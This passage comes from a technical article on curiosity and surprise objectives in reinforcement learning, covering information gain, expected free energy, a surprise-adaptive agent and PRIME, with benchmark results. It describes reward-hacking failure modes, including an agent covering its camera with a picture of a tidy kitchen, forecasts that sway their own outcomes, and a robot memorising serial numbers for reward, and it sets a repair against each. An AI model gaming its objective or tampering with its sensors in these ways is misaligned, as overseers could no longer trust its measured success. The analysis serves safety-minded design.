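Hou and colleagues tested their method in MountainCar, a simulation of a car in a valley, and added an action that freezes the car and replaces its readings with random ones. This action reduced the share of possible states that their agent visited from 77% to 67%, a relative fall of 12%. The falls for six rival methods ranged from 33% to 86%. But without the noise, four of the rivals visited more states than Hou and colleagues' agent, up to 91%. With the noise, the best rival visited 61%, and the six-point gap is small compared with the variation among the five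 runs. The method clearly resists noise better, but it may explore less when there is no noise.

### Rewarding information gain

Learning progress depends on what a model has already learned, while information gain estimates what it would learn from the next observation. It is

information gain = H(next observation) − E[H(next observation | true model)].

The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about what it will see. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew how the world worked, averaged over the models it considers possible.

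Suppose an agent knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Its total uncertainty about the next toss is 1 bit, none of it irreducible, so the toss gives 1 bit of information about the coin. If the agent instead knows that the coin is fair, its total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but all of it is irreducible, so the toss gives no information about the coin.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, compares an agent that seeks total uncertainty with one that seeks information gain. If all possible worlds are deterministic, the two objectives coincide, because none of the uncertainty is irreducible. If the worlds contain randomness, noise distracts the agent that seeks total uncertainty.

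In theory, information gain solves both the dark room problem and the noisy TV problem. In practice, agents have to approximate it because they can rarely track the probability of every possible model. Linke and colleagues note that information gain also depends on which models the agent can consider. An agent whose models cannot represent a pattern will treat it as noise and may ignore something it should learn.

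An ordinary prediction reward can sometimes replace a reward for information gain. Satsangi and colleagues trained a system to choose sensors for tracking shoppers. They compared a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one with a reward for low entropy. After a constant shift, the two rewards differ by at most log(e + *n* − 1) − 1, where *n* is the number of possible answers and the logarithm is natural. This is 0.31 for two answers and 1.46 for ten, while the highest possible entropies are 0.69 and 2.30. The guarantee is therefore fairly loose when there are many answers. The method also needs labelled training data and a target that the agent can't change.

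### Adding stated preferences

Expected free energy, which Friston's supporters use to explain why animals leave dark rooms, combines information gain with preferences. In simplified form it is

*G* = −E[log *P*(observation)] − information gain,

and the agent chooses the actions with the lowest *G*. Here *P* describes the observations that the designer wants the agent to have, and the agent must not update it from experience. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, observes that preferences of this kind work much like an explicit reward. Without them, only information gain remains.

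If *P* gives darkness a probability of 1%, the agent incurs a penalty of 6.6 bits for each step it spends in the dark. Halving an observation's preferred probability adds 1 bit to the penalty, so the agent will accept an observation half as probable under *P* if it gains more than 1 extra bit of information. A designer who has not considered this tradeoff may get an agent that is too curious or not curious enough.

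The table shows what an ideal agent would gain from each objective.

| Objective | In a dark room | In front of a noisy TV |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | A little at first, then nothing | A little while it learns how often each picture appears, then nothing |
| Information gain | Nothing once it is sure that the room stays dark | Nothing once it is sure that the pictures are random |
| Expected free energy with preferences | Depends on how much the designer wants darkness | Depends on how much the designer wants static |

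Stated preferences are about observations, so an agent that can tamper with its sensors might satisfy a preference for a tidy kitchen by putting a picture of one over its camera. Stating preferences therefore doesn't remove the need for sensors that the agent can't tamper with.

### An agent that chooses whether to seek surprise

Hugessen and colleagues found that avoiding surprise works in Butterflies but fails in the maze, and that the opposite is true of seeking it. So they built a surprise-adaptive agent that chooses between the two.

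1. Before training, a program measures the average entropy of the states that a random agent visits, *H*ᵣ.
2. At the start of each episode, a selection rule chooses whether to reward or penalize surprise. It favours the option that has worked better so far, with a bonus for the one it has tried less.
3. The agent plays and trains for one episode under that reward.
4. The program measures the entropy *H* of the states visited and gives the selection rule a score of |*H* − *H*ᵣ| / *H*ᵣ.

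The score is high when the agent has greatly raised or lowered the entropy. With the entropies that Berseth and colleagues measured in Tetris, seeking novelty would score 9% and avoiding surprise 70%, so the rule would select avoiding surprise. The score is less meaningful for continuous inputs, because their entropy depends on the units of measurement and can be zero or negative.

The surprise-adaptive agent learned to avoid surprise in Tetris and to seek it in the maze, where it consistently reached the goal. In simplified versions of Freeway and Breakout, it scored about as well as an agent trained on the game's points. In the original Freeway, it reached the other side more often than an agent that always sought surprise.

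The rule can also select the wrong objective. When Hugessen and colleagues filled the large map with butterflies, random movement already caught most of them, so catching the rest changed the entropy very little. The agent switched to seeking surprise and avoided the butterflies. At intermediate densities, it alternated between seeking and minimizing surprise.

A more serious problem is that the surprise-adaptive agent would choose the still room in the two-room example. An agent that spends half its time in each room sees observations with an entropy of 2.5 bits. It can lower this to zero, a change of 100%, by staying in the still room, but can raise it to only 3.2 bits, a change of 27%, by seeing all nine observations equally often. The rule selects the direction in which the agent can change entropy more, which may not be the useful one.

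### PRIME

Furutanpey and Dustdar object that switching between opposite rewards keeps changing what the agent is trying to learn. Their alternative, PRIME, appeared in July 2026 and uses one objective throughout:

*U* = information gain − λ × irreducible uncertainty.

While the agent has much to learn, the first term leads it to explore. Once it knows an area well, only the second term remains, and the agent prefers actions with less random results.

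The working version uses rougher measures. It replaces information gain with a bonus that shrinks each time the agent repeats an action in the same situation, falling by a factor of nearly 60 after 99 repetitions. It measures randomness by how much the next state varies, and reduces the penalty if the following four steps offer something new. It recalculates these measures only every 1,000 steps, so the reward stays fixed in between.

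Furutanpey and Dustdar tested PRIME on 10-by-10 versions of Butterflies and Maze, with 15 training runs for each method. The maze column gives each method's best success rate over 20 consecutive episodes during training, averaged across runs.

| Method | Butterflies caught per episode (of 6) | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 2.29 | 0% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| Disagreement between several prediction models | 1.72 | 100% |
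| Random network distillation | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Training on the task itself | 4.11 | 93% |

PRIME did reasonably well in both worlds with the same settings, unlike SMiRL and the disagreement method. However, random network distillation, which rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network, also did well in both. It caught slightly fewer butterflies than PRIME but was more reliable in the maze.

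By the end of training, PRIME's success rate in the maze had fallen to 4%, and every other method trained without the task reward had also declined. The theory predicts this because an agent that knows the maze has nothing left to learn there and no reason to visit the goal. Furutanpey and Dustdar suggest either keeping the version of the agent that performed best during training or combining a task reward with PRIME's reward and reducing the weight of PRIME's reward over time, both of which require the developer to measure success at the task.

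The results are also weak evidence for information gain as an objective. PRIME was supposed to estimate information gain partly from disagreement among five networks, but the networks agreed so closely that this measure fell to about one ten-millionth. That left only the count of repeated actions, which treats a position as new whenever the number of remaining butterflies changes. Catching a butterfly therefore makes the whole map count as new again, which comes close to rewarding the task directly.

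The experiments did not test whether PRIME can ignore a noisy TV, because neither world contained lasting noise (butterflies disappear when caught). They also did not include the surprise-adaptive agent.

Furutanpey and Dustdar's claim that their agent has no incentive to seek a dark room is true while the agent still has something to learn, but it can fail afterwards. In the two-room example, with λ = 0.5, the value they used, a fully informed agent gets −1.5 bits a step in the lively room and zero in the still one. It would therefore learn about the lively room and then leave it permanently.

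### Choosing a repair

Removing the opportunity to choose easy predictions is usually safer than changing the objective. If the designer can lock the door to the still room, or fix the questions that a forecaster must answer, an ordinary proper score may be enough. The table lists repairs for cases where removing the opportunity is impractical or the problem lies in the training method.

| How the score rises | Repair | Main cost | What it leaves open |
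|---|---|---|---|
| The agent seeks dull inputs | Add a reward for information gain or learning progress to a task reward | Extra models and computation | What is worth knowing |
| The agent alters its sensors | Score it with a sensor it cannot reach | Extra equipment and monitoring | Whether the agent can find a way to reach it |
| A forecast sways a decision | Score forecasters against each other | A second forecaster and a list of actions | Collusion and unequal knowledge |
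| A published forecast changes the outcome | Score only forecasts that nobody read | Some answers go unused | What happens once people read the forecast |
| People who are hard to predict leave | Keep scoring a fixed sample of the original users | Following up people who have left | Changes in those who stay |
| Training favours influence over later data | Swap learners between environments | Slower learning | It failed on the simulated news site |
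| The system makes its own targets alike | Add variance terms and track effective rank on held-out data | More settings to tune | Whether the varied codes are useful |
| Training amplifies a small prediction reward | Remove the division by the group's spread | Little in the ALFWorld tests | Whether the prediction reward helps at all |

Information gain needs the most care as a reward, because the world contains an almost unlimited supply of useless facts. A warehouse robot could spend years memorizing the serial numbers on boxes. Each number is new and learnable, so the robot would keep earning reward without moving any boxes, even if information gain were estimated more accurately.

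The designer can instead reward information about a named target, such as where the next parcel is. Another option is BayesExp, an idealized agent that Leike describes. It explores whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold, and otherwise acts to earn its ordinary reward. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so small gains eventually justify exploring. For the robot, the ordinary reward could be a point for each parcel delivered. But while exploring, the robot would still value a serial number as much as a parcel's location if both offered the same number of bits.
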